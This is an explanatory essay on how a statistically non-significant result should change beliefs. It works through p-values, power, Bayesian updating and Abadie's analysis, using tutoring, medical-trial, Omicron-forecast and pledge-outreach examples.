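# What a statistically non-significant result should do to your beliefs

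## What does a non-significant result say, and what is it taken to say?

A statistically non-significant result, or null result, is one whose p-value is above a chosen threshold, usually 0.05. Such results are common in medicine, psychology, ecology and the social sciences, where researchers test whether a treatment works or whether two quantities are related. Many readers conclude from a null result that there is no effect, a habit statisticians have criticised for more than half a century. Others, better trained, conclude that the study was uninformative. This second reading gets less criticism, though it can discard just as much information. In Bayesian statistics, the result instead changes, by a little or a lot, how probable the reader should think each possible effect size is.

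### The numbers behind the phrase

Suppose researchers want to know whether a tutoring programme raises pupils' test scores. They randomly assign pupils to tutoring or no tutoring, test everyone at the end, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference they would get with an unlimited supply of pupils is the effect size, and the difference they get with the pupils they have is the estimate. Both are expressed here in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. An effect of 0.2 on this scale is conventionally considered small, as Patra and Jha (2026) note in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of statistical reform. Suppose also that the school district would not pay for a gain below 0.20, so 0.20 is the smallest effect that matters.

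The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect due to chance alone. For two groups of n pupils each, it is roughly √(2/n), so 800 pupils per group give a standard error of 0.05 and 50 per group give 0.20. Precision is one divided by the squared standard error, so it is 400 for the larger study and 25 for the smaller. The larger study has 16 times as many pupils and 16 times the precision.

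The z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error. The null hypothesis here is that tutoring has an effect of exactly zero. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a z-value at least as far from zero as the one observed, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and the study's other assumptions were true. A z-value of 1.96 gives a p-value of 5%, the usual threshold. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

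A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. When interpreting a null result, it is more useful to know that the interval contains every effect size the same data would not reject at the 0.05 level. If zero lies inside the interval, the result is non-significant, but the test would not reject any other value inside it either.

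Power is the probability that a test comes out significant if the effect has a stated size. For a true effect δ well above zero, power is approximately Φ(δ/SE − 1.96), where SE is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Here are three invented tutoring studies, with their power for an effect of 0.20.

| | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in total | 1,600 | 100 | 100 |
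| Estimate | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| z-value | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| p-value | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.14 to 0.64 | −0.34 to 0.44 |
| Power if the true effect is 0.20 | 98% | 17% | 17% |

A summary that reported only that all three results are non-significant would make them look alike. But Study A's interval ends at 0.15, below any gain the district would pay for. Study B's best estimate is a gain of 0.25, which would be well worth paying for, and its interval runs from slight harm to a very large benefit. Study C has the same estimate as Study A but is a quarter as accurate, so its interval includes both serious harm and a benefit twice as large as the district requires.

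The p-values are a poor guide to whether a study is evidence against a worthwhile gain. Someone who took a high p-value as support for "no effect" would think Study C, with a p-value of 0.80, gave the strongest support of the three, although its data barely distinguish a useless programme from a good one. Study A has a p-value of only 0.32, but its data make a worthwhile gain look unlikely.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

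The Bayesian reading begins with a prior, the probabilities a reader gives to the possible effect sizes before seeing the data. In a simplified example, a reader thinks tutoring either does nothing or raises scores by exactly 0.20, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%.

The next step is to find the likelihood, which is how probable the observed estimate is under each possibility. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, so the likelihood of a true effect δ is proportional to exp(−(estimate − δ)² / (2 × SE²)). For Study A this gives 0.607 if the effect is zero, because the estimate is one standard error away, and 0.011 if the effect is 0.20, because the estimate is then three standard errors away. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 55 in favour of zero.

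By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the data equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio. Even odds become 55 to 1, so the reader's probability for zero rises from 50% to an updated, or posterior, probability of about 98%. A reader who started out 90% confident of the 0.20 gain would still end with about 86% on zero.

The same arithmetic gives quite different answers for the small studies. Study C has a likelihood ratio of 1.28, which raises the even-handed reader's probability of zero only slightly, from 50% to 56%. For Study B the ratio is 0.47, and the probability of zero falls to 32%. This non-significant result makes the reader more confident that tutoring works because the estimate of 0.25 is closer to 0.20 than to zero, and the significance test does not compare those two values.

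Real readers spread their prior over a range of effect sizes, not just two, and by the same principle the likelihood raises the probability of some sizes and lowers that of others. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, describe the move from prior to posterior as a reallocation of credibility among the possible values. They also point out that this Bayesian approach requires treating probability as a degree of belief, whereas in the frequentist methods behind the p-value and the confidence interval, probability is a long-run frequency of events. On the frequentist view, the sentence "there is a 98% probability that tutoring does nothing" has no meaning, because the programme either does something or does not.

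### What the inventors of the tests allowed

The founders of frequentist testing disagreed about what to conclude from a test that does not reject the null hypothesis. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance testing in the 1920s, saw the p-value as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis in the case at hand. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, recount that Fisher first proposed a level such as 0.05 to mark results worth further attention. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one is not evidence for any particular hypothesis, because Fisher's test has no alternative hypothesis under which the data might have been less probable. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Fisher wrote that experiments may disprove a null hypothesis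 but never prove or establish it.

In the 1930s, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an alternative hypothesis to significance testing. Before collecting data, researchers state this alternative and decide which results will lead them to reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise, they accept it. Over many studies, this rule has two error rates. One is the share of true null hypotheses it rejects, usually set at 5%. The other is how often it accepts the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, which equals one minus the power. Accepting a hypothesis here means deciding to act as if it held, without committing to believe it. Neyman later called this approach inductive behaviour to distinguish it from Fisher's inductive inference.

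If the district adopted such a rule, it would buy tutoring only after a significant result. If the true gain is 0.20, it would wrongly turn down the programme about 2% of the time with a study of Study A's size, and about 83% of the time with 100 pupils, as in Studies B and C. Only the first error rate is acceptable, so the scheme depends on planning. Harms and Lakens describe an imaginary trial of meditation for back pain, in which the researchers allow a 1% risk of a false alarm and want 90% power for an effect of 0.30. They need 332 patients in each group for "accept" to carry a tolerable risk.

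Researchers commonly mix the two schemes. They compute Fisher's p-value and compare it with a fixed threshold, as Neyman and Pearson did, but often skip Neyman and Pearson's step of choosing an alternative and securing the power to detect it. If the result is non-significant, they write that there is no effect. Fisher would have forbidden that conclusion. Neyman and Pearson would have let them act on it if the power was adequate, but would not have called it knowledge about the tutoring.

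### Absence of evidence

The best-known warning against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect is the title of a one-page note in the *British Medical Journal*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995). The two medical statisticians objected to doctors calling a trial "negative" when it showed no significant difference between treatments. The word implied that the trial had shown there was no difference, they argued, when usually it had shown only a lack of evidence for one.

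Altman and Bland objected mostly to trials that were too small. In one trial, doctors compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. Altman and Bland put the chance of a significant result at 5% if the treatments really differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. A test with a 5% threshold gives a significant result just as often when there is no difference, so the trial could barely detect the difference it was designed to find. The researchers still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

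The same mistake can build up over a literature, as it did with streptokinase and similar drugs, which dissolve clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials gave a significant result, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Someone who counted each trial as a yes or a no would have found nineteen to five against the treatment. Altman and Bland blame this way of reading trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated what streptokinase could do.

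A null result can count against an effect when, as in Study A, a worthwhile effect would very probably have shown up and did not. People often take the slogan to mean that this is never possible, but Altman and Bland did not go that far. They wrote that a non-significant trial *usually* shows only an absence of evidence. They advised readers who hear that there is "no evidence" for something to ask first whether there are any data and, if there are, to look at the size of the association and its uncertainty as well as the p-value. They did agree with Fisher that nobody can ever prove that a relation is absent.

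### How often authors write "no effect"

Several teams have since measured how common the error is by classifying sentences about non-significant results in published articles. Fidler, Burgman and colleagues (*Impact of Criticism of Null-Hypothesis Significance Testing on Statistical Reporting Practices*, 2006) studied two conservation biology journals and two ecology journals. In sociology, Bernardi, Chakhaia and Leopold (*'Sing me a song with social significance'*, 2017) reviewed every article that used regression models in the *European Sociological Review* over two five-year periods. In psychology, Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (*Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, 2018) screened 412 abstracts from three leading journals, and Murphy, Merz and colleagues (*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, 2025) read discussion sections in ten journals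 of varied standing. In medicine, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (*A review of high impact journals*, 2022) examined the abstract conclusions of randomised trials from four top general journals.

| Field and years | What the coders read | Share reading non-significant as "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation biology, 2001–2002 | 74 articles with a null result | 47% |
| Conservation biology, 2005 | 67 articles with a null result | 63% |
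| Ecology, 2005 (the journal *Ecology*) | 38 articles with a null result | 74% |
| Ecology, 2005 (*Journal of Ecology*) | 43 articles with a significance test | 79% |
| Sociology, 2000–2004 and 2010–2014 | 356 articles | about half |
| Psychology, 2015 | 137 statements in abstracts | 72% |
| Psychology, 2009, 2015 and 2021 | 599 discussion sections | 76% to 85% (model estimate) |
| Medicine, 2017–2020 | 50 trials with a null main result | 56% |

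The figure most people quote, about half, comes from a 2019 comment in *Nature* by Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane that called for retiring statistical significance. They pooled earlier surveys of 791 articles in five journals, including the conservation biology and sociology counts above.

The apparent size of the problem depends a good deal on what coders count as an error. Of the 98 misreadings that Aczel and colleagues found, 66 concerned only the sample, in wording such as "there was no difference between the groups". The other 32, or 23% of all the statements, claimed that the effect was absent in general. The 66 could be defended as shorthand that any trained reader understands as "no significant difference". Aczel and colleagues grant that authors may not mean such sentences literally, but reply that they are nearly always false as written, because two measured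 averages are almost never exactly equal, and that lay readers cannot tell they are shorthand.

Murphy and colleagues used still broader criteria and also counted phrases like "the groups were similar". When an article had several relevant sentences, they coded the most revealing one, which was very often the mistaken one, and this raises their figure. Their stricter estimate, which covers articles that explicitly deny an effect in the population, is 54% to 62%, and it seems the fairer figure. Only 4% to 8% of the articles openly considered that the study might have missed a real effect.

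It is less clear whether things are getting worse. Bernardi and colleagues report a decline in practice between their two periods, and the conservation biology share rose from 47% to 63% within a few years. That rise has a p-value of roughly 0.07, so anyone who reads a non-significant result as showing no effect would conclude that the share had not risen. Murphy and colleagues had predicted an improvement from 2009 to 2021 but found no significant change.

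More complete reporting has not ended the habit. Of the 50 medical abstracts, 48 gave a confidence interval, but only one drew on the values inside it for its conclusion. Hemming and colleagues discuss ORBITA, a trial in 230 patients with angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries). The researchers compared a procedure that opens the arteries with a sham version and measured how long patients could exercise afterwards. Patients who had the real procedure gained 16.6 seconds more, with an interval from −8.9 to 42.0 and a p-value of 0.20. The trial was planned around a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside that interval. Yet according to the abstract, the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo would. ORBITA's z-value is about 1.3, similar to Study B's, and its result is ambiguous in the same way.

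Loose wording is probably not the whole explanation, because people make related mistakes when questioned directly. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that had tested more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers on such concepts, and found misunderstandings in every group. A common one was to treat the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis. Anyone who believes that p = 0.80 means an 80% chance of no effect will sincerely report "no effect". Bernardi (2017), in *The persistent ritual of null hypothesis significance testing*, suggests that publishing pressure also contributes, because a yes-or-no answer speeds up academic production and a paper that admits it cannot draw a firm conclusion is harder to publish.

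### A verdict or a shift

There are therefore two competing ways to read a null result. The first treats it as a verdict on a hypothesis. Crudely, the verdict is "no effect". More carefully, it is "not rejected", which leaves the reader to suspend judgement or to act under a rule with known error rates. More refined methods include Bayes factors, which weigh an effect of exactly zero against a range of other sizes, and equivalence tests, in which researchers try to reject every effect large enough to matter. All of these methods judge one hypothesis or compare two. Sometimes a verdict is needed, as when the school district must decide whether to buy the programme.

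On the other reading, the result changes a probability distribution. The reader starts with probabilities spread over many effect sizes, multiplies them by the likelihood, and ends with a new distribution, which may be narrower, centred elsewhere, or nearly the same as before. The 0.05 threshold has no special role, so an estimate with a p-value of 0.06 moves the distribution almost exactly as far as one with 0.04. Studies A, B and C, which get the same careful verdict, shift the distribution in three different ways. The drawback is that two people who begin with different prior distributions will end with different conclusions, and a frequentist may fairly ask why a scientific conclusion should depend on what its reader believed beforehand.

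## What can a reader learn from the words "not significant" alone?

Headlines, abstracts and colleagues often report only that a study found no significant effect, leaving out the estimate and the standard error. Bayes' theorem still applies to this limited information. A non-significant result is more probable if a treatment does nothing than if it has a large effect, so it should lower a reader's belief in the large effect. The size of this change depends mainly on the study's power.

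### The likelihood of a verdict

Take again the reader who thinks that tutoring either does nothing or raises test scores by exactly 0.20 standard deviations. If tutoring does nothing, a test at the 0.05 threshold comes out non-significant 95% of the time, or 1 − α of the time for a threshold α. If tutoring raises scores by 0.20, the probability of a non-significant result is one minus the power. Dividing the 1 − α by this second probability gives the likelihood ratio in favour of no effect:

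likelihood ratio = (1 − α) / (1 − power)

The table applies the formula to a reader who starts at 50%. The last column shows what the same reader would believe after a significant result instead, for which the likelihood ratio in favour of the effect is power / α.

| Power | Likelihood ratio for no effect after a null result | Probability of the effect after a null result | Probability of the effect after a significant result |
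|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 17% | 94% |
| 20% | 1.19 | 46% | 80% |

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power. If a study achieves it, a null result should lower a reader's belief that the effect is real from 50% to about 17%. That is a large drop, but it doesn't rule out the effect. A reader who began 90% confident that tutoring works would still be 65% confident. At 20% power, a null result should barely change either reader's belief.

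Null results from low-powered studies can still add up. Nine of them from independent studies with 20% power have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.7 in favour of no effect, about the same as a single null result at 80% power. Significant results have to be included in the same product, and they can outweigh a larger number of null results. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 24 streptokinase trials, five of them significant, had 20% power to detect the drugs' real benefit. Each of the five significant results then multiplies the odds of a benefit by 4, and each of the nineteen null results divides them by 1.19. The product is about 39 to 1 in favour of the drugs, the reverse of what a simple count suggests. A proper calculation would use each trial's own power, but the simple count clearly understates the evidence for a benefit, because at low power a null result is almost as likely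 with a benefit as without one, while a significant result is about four times as likely with one.

The answer also depends on which effect the reader has in mind, because a study has a different power for every effect size. Study A, with 1,600 pupils, has 98% power to detect a gain of 0.20, so a non-significant result is 46 times as likely if tutoring has no effect as it is if tutoring produces that gain. The ratio falls to 6.4 for a gain of 0.15, 2.0 for 0.10 and 1.1 for 0.05. Someone who knows only that Study A's result was non-significant has good reason to doubt that tutoring is worth buying, but almost no reason to think its effect is exactly zero rather than 0.05.

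### Why a null result cannot count for nothing

Many researchers would take a significant result as support for their theory, and dismiss a non-significant one as the product of too small a study. Probability theory does not allow this combination. Let H be the hypothesis that the effect exists, S a significant result and N a non-significant one. By the law of total probability,

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | N) × P(N)

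The reader's present belief is therefore a weighted average of the two beliefs the reader might hold after the study. If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it. Rearranging the terms gives the size of the fall:

P(H) − P(H | N) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(H | S) − P(H)]

Before the data arrive, the average of the confidence levels a reader might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the reader's current confidence. Anyone who expects a study to raise their confidence on balance should have raised it already. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives this principle its popular name. Mathematicians call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations.

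The principle allows the two possible results to change belief by very different amounts. With 20% power and a prior of 50%, the reader gives a significant result a probability of only 12.5%. That result would raise belief in the effect by 30 percentage points, to 80%. A non-significant result, with a probability of 87.5%, would lower it by 4.3 points, to 46%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes balance exactly. So a study's small size justifies lowering one's belief only a little, but not leaving it unchanged.

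After a null result, researchers sometimes learn that half the tutors never turned up or that the test papers went missing. This is information about the study beyond the result itself, and it can justify reversing most of the change in belief that the result prompted. But researchers who look for such faults only after null results will find them only in those studies and end up with a biased record of which studies to trust.

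### Fossils and the slogan

If null results must count for something, then "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true of them. The philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood to reach this conclusion about the slogan in general. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In Sober's main example, biologists test whether two species have a common ancestor by digging for a fossil intermediate between them. Finding one would favour common ancestry, so failing to find one must favour separate ancestry, at least slightly.

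Strevens (2008), replying to Sober in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls the underlying theorem the "risk principle": any test that could support a hypothesis also puts it at risk. He excludes cases in which no search took place. If the expedition's truck broke down on the way to the fossil beds, the lack of a fossil has no bearing on ancestry.

An example with invented numbers shows why the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" still sounds right. Suppose an expedition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an intermediate fossil if the species share an ancestor, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if they do not. Finding one favours common ancestry by 10 to 1. Finding none favours separate ancestry by 0.9999 to 0.999, or about 1.001 to 1. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

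Strevens objects that this turns the slogan into its own denial, and suggests that statisticians mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. To say how strongly a failed search counts against a fossil species having existed, one must know how probable the failure would be if it had. That depends on how the animals lived, how often they fossilised and where the expedition dug, which experts will disagree about. They can agree that the failure is evidence against the species having existed, but not on how strong that evidence is. A successful search does not have this problem, because the probability of digging up a fossil of a species that never existed is zero, so everyone can agree that the species existed. Strevens offers this as an interpretation and does not fully endorse it. It implies that no amount of fruitless searching is ever scientific evidence that something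 does not exist, which Strevens concedes may go a little too far.

The objection has less force against significance tests than against fossil hunts. The researcher's choice of threshold fixes the probability of a non-significant result when there is no effect, and anyone can calculate the power for a stated effect from the sample size and the spread of the measurements. Readers can still disagree about which effect sizes to take seriously, and how seriously. For example, two readers of Study A will agree that its verdict of "not significant" counts 46 to 1 against a gain of 0.20, but may disagree about whether anyone should have expected a gain that large.

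Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that geologists and others who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. This practice would make no sense if absence counted only when a find was highly expected. Brewer proposes that such arguments are useful because they prompt researchers to investigate related assumptions, such as how well the rocks preserve traces. But under the likelihood calculation, absence counts as evidence whenever a find would be more probable if the thing existed than if it didn't. A low expectation of a find makes that evidence weak, but not worthless.

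"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly right about a non-significant result when power is low, and exactly right when power equals the significance threshold. The octreotide trial that Altman and Bland criticised had 5% power to detect a worthwhile difference. A non-significant result was therefore as likely if that difference existed as if there was none (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.95, or 1), so the words "not significant" should not have changed anybody's belief about a difference of that size. At 80% or 95% power the slogan is wrong, because a non-significant result is then evidence against the difference.

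### A forecast before and after a null result

We rarely see a group of people state their probabilities before and after a single null result. One case comes from the first weeks of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, when Delta was the dominant variant. On 29 November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its users' probability estimates, opened the question *Will the Omicron variant be less lethal than Delta?*

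On 16 December, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London reported on confirmed infections in England, with test samples taken up to 11 December. They used regression to find which characteristics distinguished Omicron cases from the others, which were mostly Delta. Neither hospitalisation nor infection without symptoms was significantly associated with Omicron, and the team concluded that there were "at most limited changes in severity". Al Jazeera headlined its story *‘No evidence’ Omicron milder than Delta, British researchers say*.

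The forecasters reacted more mildly than the headline writers. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* that their consensus probability of Omicron being less lethal fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out. It soon recovered and had reached 80% by the time of the post.

A fall from 72% to 63% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 against the variant being milder. Learning only that the result was "not significant" would give the same ratio if the study had 37% power. The comparison is rough because the forecasters could read the whole report, other news was arriving, and their question was about deaths, while the study was about hospital visits and symptoms. Still, a modest update was reasonable because the study ended only five days before publication, when many of the infected had had little time to become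 seriously ill.

On 22 December Ferguson and colleagues published a second analysis, which linked cases from the first half of the month to hospital records. This time they found that the risk of attending hospital was 20–25% lower with Omicron than with Delta, and the risk of staying a day or more was 40–45% lower. Researchers in six European countries later estimated, in *A standardised protocol for relative SARS-CoV-2 variant severity assessment*, that the death rate among people infected with the first form of Omicron was 0.31 times the rate for Delta. The Metaculus question closed with the answer yes.

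So the null result moved the forecast away from the truth for a time, but that does not make the move a mistake. People who are 72% sure of something, and who would become surer after a significant result, have to become less sure after a non-significant one, and some of them will move in the wrong direction. We can't tell from a single episode whether nine points was the right amount.

A result reported as "not significant" without the study's power could come from a study with a 5% chance of detecting the effect or from one with a 95% chance. The phrase "no evidence" has the same defect. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, Alexander complains that journalists use it both when a claim is plausible but nobody has checked it, as with early reports of "no evidence" that the coronavirus spread between people, and when researchers have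 looked hard and the claim is false.

### A reader who knows only the verdict and the sample size

The calculations so far compare no effect with one particular effect. In *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, Abadie (2020) worked out a more general version for readers who consider a range of effect sizes possible. He concluded that in much of economics, a non-significant result should change beliefs more than a significant one, contrary to a common assumption.

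The model has a reader whose prior for the effect size δ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A researcher takes n measurements of the effect, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that the standard error of their average is 1/√n. The reader learns n and whether the result was significant, but not the estimate. For any true effect δ, the probability of a significant result is

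power(δ) = Φ(√n δ − 1.96) + Φ(−√n δ − 1.96)

where the second term covers significant results in the negative direction. The reader does not know δ, and so averages the power over the prior. The average, called R here, is the probability the reader gives to a significant result before the study:

R = Φ((√n μ − 1.96) / √(1 + nσ²)) + Φ((−√n μ − 1.96) / √(1 + nσ²))

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior density p(δ | verdict) for each verdict:

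p(δ | not significant) = p(δ) × (1 − power(δ)) / (1 − R)

p(δ | significant) = p(δ) × power(δ) / R

After a non-significant result, the reader multiplies the prior probability of each effect size by the chance of getting such a result if the effect were that size, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Large effects that the study would almost always have detected become very improbable, and effects near zero become more probable.

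In Abadie's worked example, the prior mean is 1, the prior standard deviation is 1 and n is 10, which gives an R of 0.70. The table applies the formulas at four effect sizes.

| True effect | Power | Prior density multiplied by, after a null result | Prior density multiplied by, after a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.39 | 1.26 |
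| 2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.42 |

A significant result mostly rules out effects near zero and raises the probability density elsewhere by less than half. A null result triples the density at zero and all but rules out an effect of 2. Before the study, the reader gives a 38% chance that the effect lies between −0.79 and 0.79, the range that a null result makes more probable. A null result raises that chance by 53 points, to 91%, while a significant one lowers it by 22 points, to 16%.

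### The identity

The ratio of those two shifts, about 2.4, is no accident. Abadie derives it from the same law of total probability that forces a null result to count for something, now applied to each effect size:

p(δ) = p(δ | not significant) × (1 − R) + p(δ | significant) × R

Dividing by p(δ) and rearranging gives

|1 − p(δ | not significant) / p(δ)| = [R / (1 − R)] × |1 − p(δ | significant) / p(δ)|

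Each expression between bars is the proportional change that a verdict makes to the density at δ. The change from a null result is R / (1 − R) times the change from a significant one at every effect size. In the example, that ratio is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.4, in every row of the table. At an effect of 1, a null result removes 61% of the density and a significant one adds 26%. Because the ratio is the same everywhere, it also holds for the distribution as a whole if we measure change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The 53 and 22 points above are such distances.

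The identity does not depend on normal distributions. If a reader thinks a significant result is more likely than not, a null result will change that reader's beliefs more than a significant one would. A reader can expect a significant result even when the study has little power to detect the effect at the centre of the prior. With a prior mean of 0.1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and n of 100, the power for an effect of 0.1 is 17%, but R is 85%, because most of the prior lies on effects much further from zero in either direction. Here a null result changes beliefs more than five times as much as a significant one.

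### Very large studies

The imbalance grows with sample size. In the worked example, R rises from 0.70 at n = 10 to 0.905 at n = 100, 0.970 at n = 1,000 and 0.991 at n = 10,000, and the ratio goes from 2.4 to about 10, 32 and 100. A reader with a smooth prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero. They therefore expect a big enough study to detect the effect, and learn almost nothing when it does. Abadie proves that, in the limit, a significant result leaves the prior density unchanged everywhere except at zero, where it falls to α times its former value. A null result concentrates the posterior at zero. The chance of missing any particular non-zero effect shrinks exponentially with n, but the overall chance of a null result under the reader's prior shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n, because the prior always gives some probability to effects too small to detect reliably. So almost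 all null results in large studies come from effects very near zero.

The limits are different for readers who give some prior probability q to an effect of exactly zero. As n grows, R approaches qα + (1 − q). With q = 0.5 and α = 0.05, that is 0.525, and the two results change beliefs by similar amounts. After a null result, the probability of zero approaches 100%. After a significant one, it falls to 4.8%, and the density at every other effect size rises by a factor of 1/0.525, or 1.9. That factor is at least 2 only if q is 0.526 or more. With q = 0.9, R is only 0.145 and the ranking reverses, so a significant result changes beliefs more. It lowers the probability of zero from 90% to 31%, while a null result raises it to 100%.

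Abadie thinks such priors rarely fit economics, where a policy's effect may well be close to zero but there is no special reason to expect it to be exactly zero. They better suit problems such as tests of extrasensory perception or searches through thousands of genes for the few involved in a disease. They also lead to Lindley's paradox, a conflict between significance tests and Bayesian tests in large studies.

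The model assumes that readers learn only whether a result is significant. This is artificial and favors null results, because someone who hears that tutoring *significantly raised* scores also learns the sign of the estimate. In the online appendix, Abadie adds the sign. In very large studies, a significant positive result then rules out negative effects and multiplies the belief in positive ones by 1/Φ(μ/σ). This factor can be large for someone who had expected a negative effect, but it is never more than 2 if the prior mean is zero or above. In the worked example it is 1.19. A null result still concentrates belief at zero. Knowing the sign therefore adds most to a significant result when the direction of the effect was in doubt, and economists often have firm views about direction, for example that more schooling raises wages.

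The appendix also replaces the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero with the hypothesis that it lies within a stated distance of zero. In a very large study, a significant result then rules out every effect in that range, and a non-significant result rules out every effect outside it. Both results are informative if the range is wide, but if it is narrow, a significant result again adds almost nothing to what the reader already believed.

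### Do the conditions hold?

Abadie tests the argument on 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, which other researchers had repeated. The prior comes from the results of the repeats and has a mean of 0.39 standard deviations and a spread of 0.37. The original experiments had a median of 120 participants. These figures give an R of 0.56, and a null result changes beliefs 1.29 times as much as a significant one. This advantage is much smaller than in the worked example, and Abadie gives two reasons to think it is still too high. The experiments had all been published, and journals favour significant results, so the prior probably contains too few effects near zero. The results of the repeats also include sampling noise, which makes the spread of true effects look wider than it is.

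The noise is a minor problem, since removing it would lower R only to 0.55 if the repeats had 120 participants each. Publication bias is more serious. If the average effect in all the experiments that economists run, published or not, were half as large, at 0.19, Abadie's formula would give an R of 0.43, and a null result would change beliefs only 0.77 times as much as a significant one. The calibration therefore doesn't settle which result is more informative, and the safest reading is that the two are about equally informative in experiments of this kind.

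The ranking clearly reverses among the medical trials in the Cochrane reviews, where about 29% of results are significant and the ratio is 0.29 / 0.71, or roughly 0.4. A reader who considers a new trial typical of that collection should change their beliefs less than half as much after a null result as after a significant one. The ratio is even lower, one seventh, for the readers in the first table above, with 20% power and a prior of 50%.

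In general, the verdict a reader thought less likely changes that reader's beliefs more, and the ratio of the two changes equals the odds against that verdict. Weighted by how often they occur, the two verdicts therefore change beliefs equally. In the worked example, a significant result moves the probability by 22 points and occurs 70% of the time, while a null result moves it by 53 points and occurs 30% of the time, and both products are about 16. Abadie's claim is about a null result that has already occurred, and it is a reason not to treat all null results as failed studies. It also implies that when journals select for significance in a field where R is high, they discard the more informative results.

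Abadie chose to model a reader with very little information because a significance test is most informative to such a reader. Most published studies also give an estimate and a standard error. Under what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, readers should reason from the most specific description of the data they have. "The estimate was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.20" is more specific than "not significant", and implies it. As Abadie points out, the verdict adds nothing once readers know the estimate and its precision, so the paper recommends reporting confidence intervals.

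The tutoring studies show how much the verdict leaves out, again for the reader who starts at 50%.

| Probability that tutoring does nothing | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After hearing only "not significant" | 98% | 53% | 53% |
| After seeing the estimate | 98% | 32% | 56% |

For Study A, the verdict alone is almost as informative as the full data, because with 98% power a null result is very improbable if the gain is real. Studies B and C have the same size and the same verdict, so 53% is the right answer for both if a reader knows only the verdict. That figure averages over all the non-significant estimates that a study of 100 pupils could have produced. Study B's estimate of 0.25 is at the favourable end of that range, so its full data support a real gain even though its verdict alone counts against one.

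## How should belief move when the estimate and its precision are known?

A reader who has the estimate and its standard error can calculate how probable that estimate was under each possible effect size, instead of how probable a non-significant result was. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the prior covers only a few effect sizes.

### Fourteen conversations and no pledges

Members of Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider highly effective. In January 2017, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that about one in ten people members talked to seemed to take the pledge within a month. Some readers doubted this, and *Proposal for an Pre-registered Experiment in EA Outreach* proposed a test. According to *Outcome of GWWC Outreach Experiment* (2017), six people volunteered, and four of them contacted a total of 14 people.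 Six of the 14 expressed interest, but none had pledged when the test ended 15 days later.

Suppose a reader had thought there was a 70% chance that such conversations have no effect, a 25% chance that they lead to a pledge rate of 1%, and a 5% chance that they lead to a rate of 10%. If each person pledges with probability r, the probability that none of 14 people pledges is (1 − r)¹⁴. Multiplying this probability by the prior for each rate, then dividing by the total of 0.929, gives the posterior.

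| Pledge rate | Prior | Probability of no pledges | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 100% | 0.700 | 75% |
| 1% | 25% | 87% | 0.217 | 23% |
| 10% | 5% | 23% | 0.011 | 1% |

The probability of a 10% rate has fallen by three quarters, and that rate is now close to ruled out, while the probability of a 1% rate has hardly changed. Fourteen people are too few to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of zero, since no pledges is the likely outcome either way.

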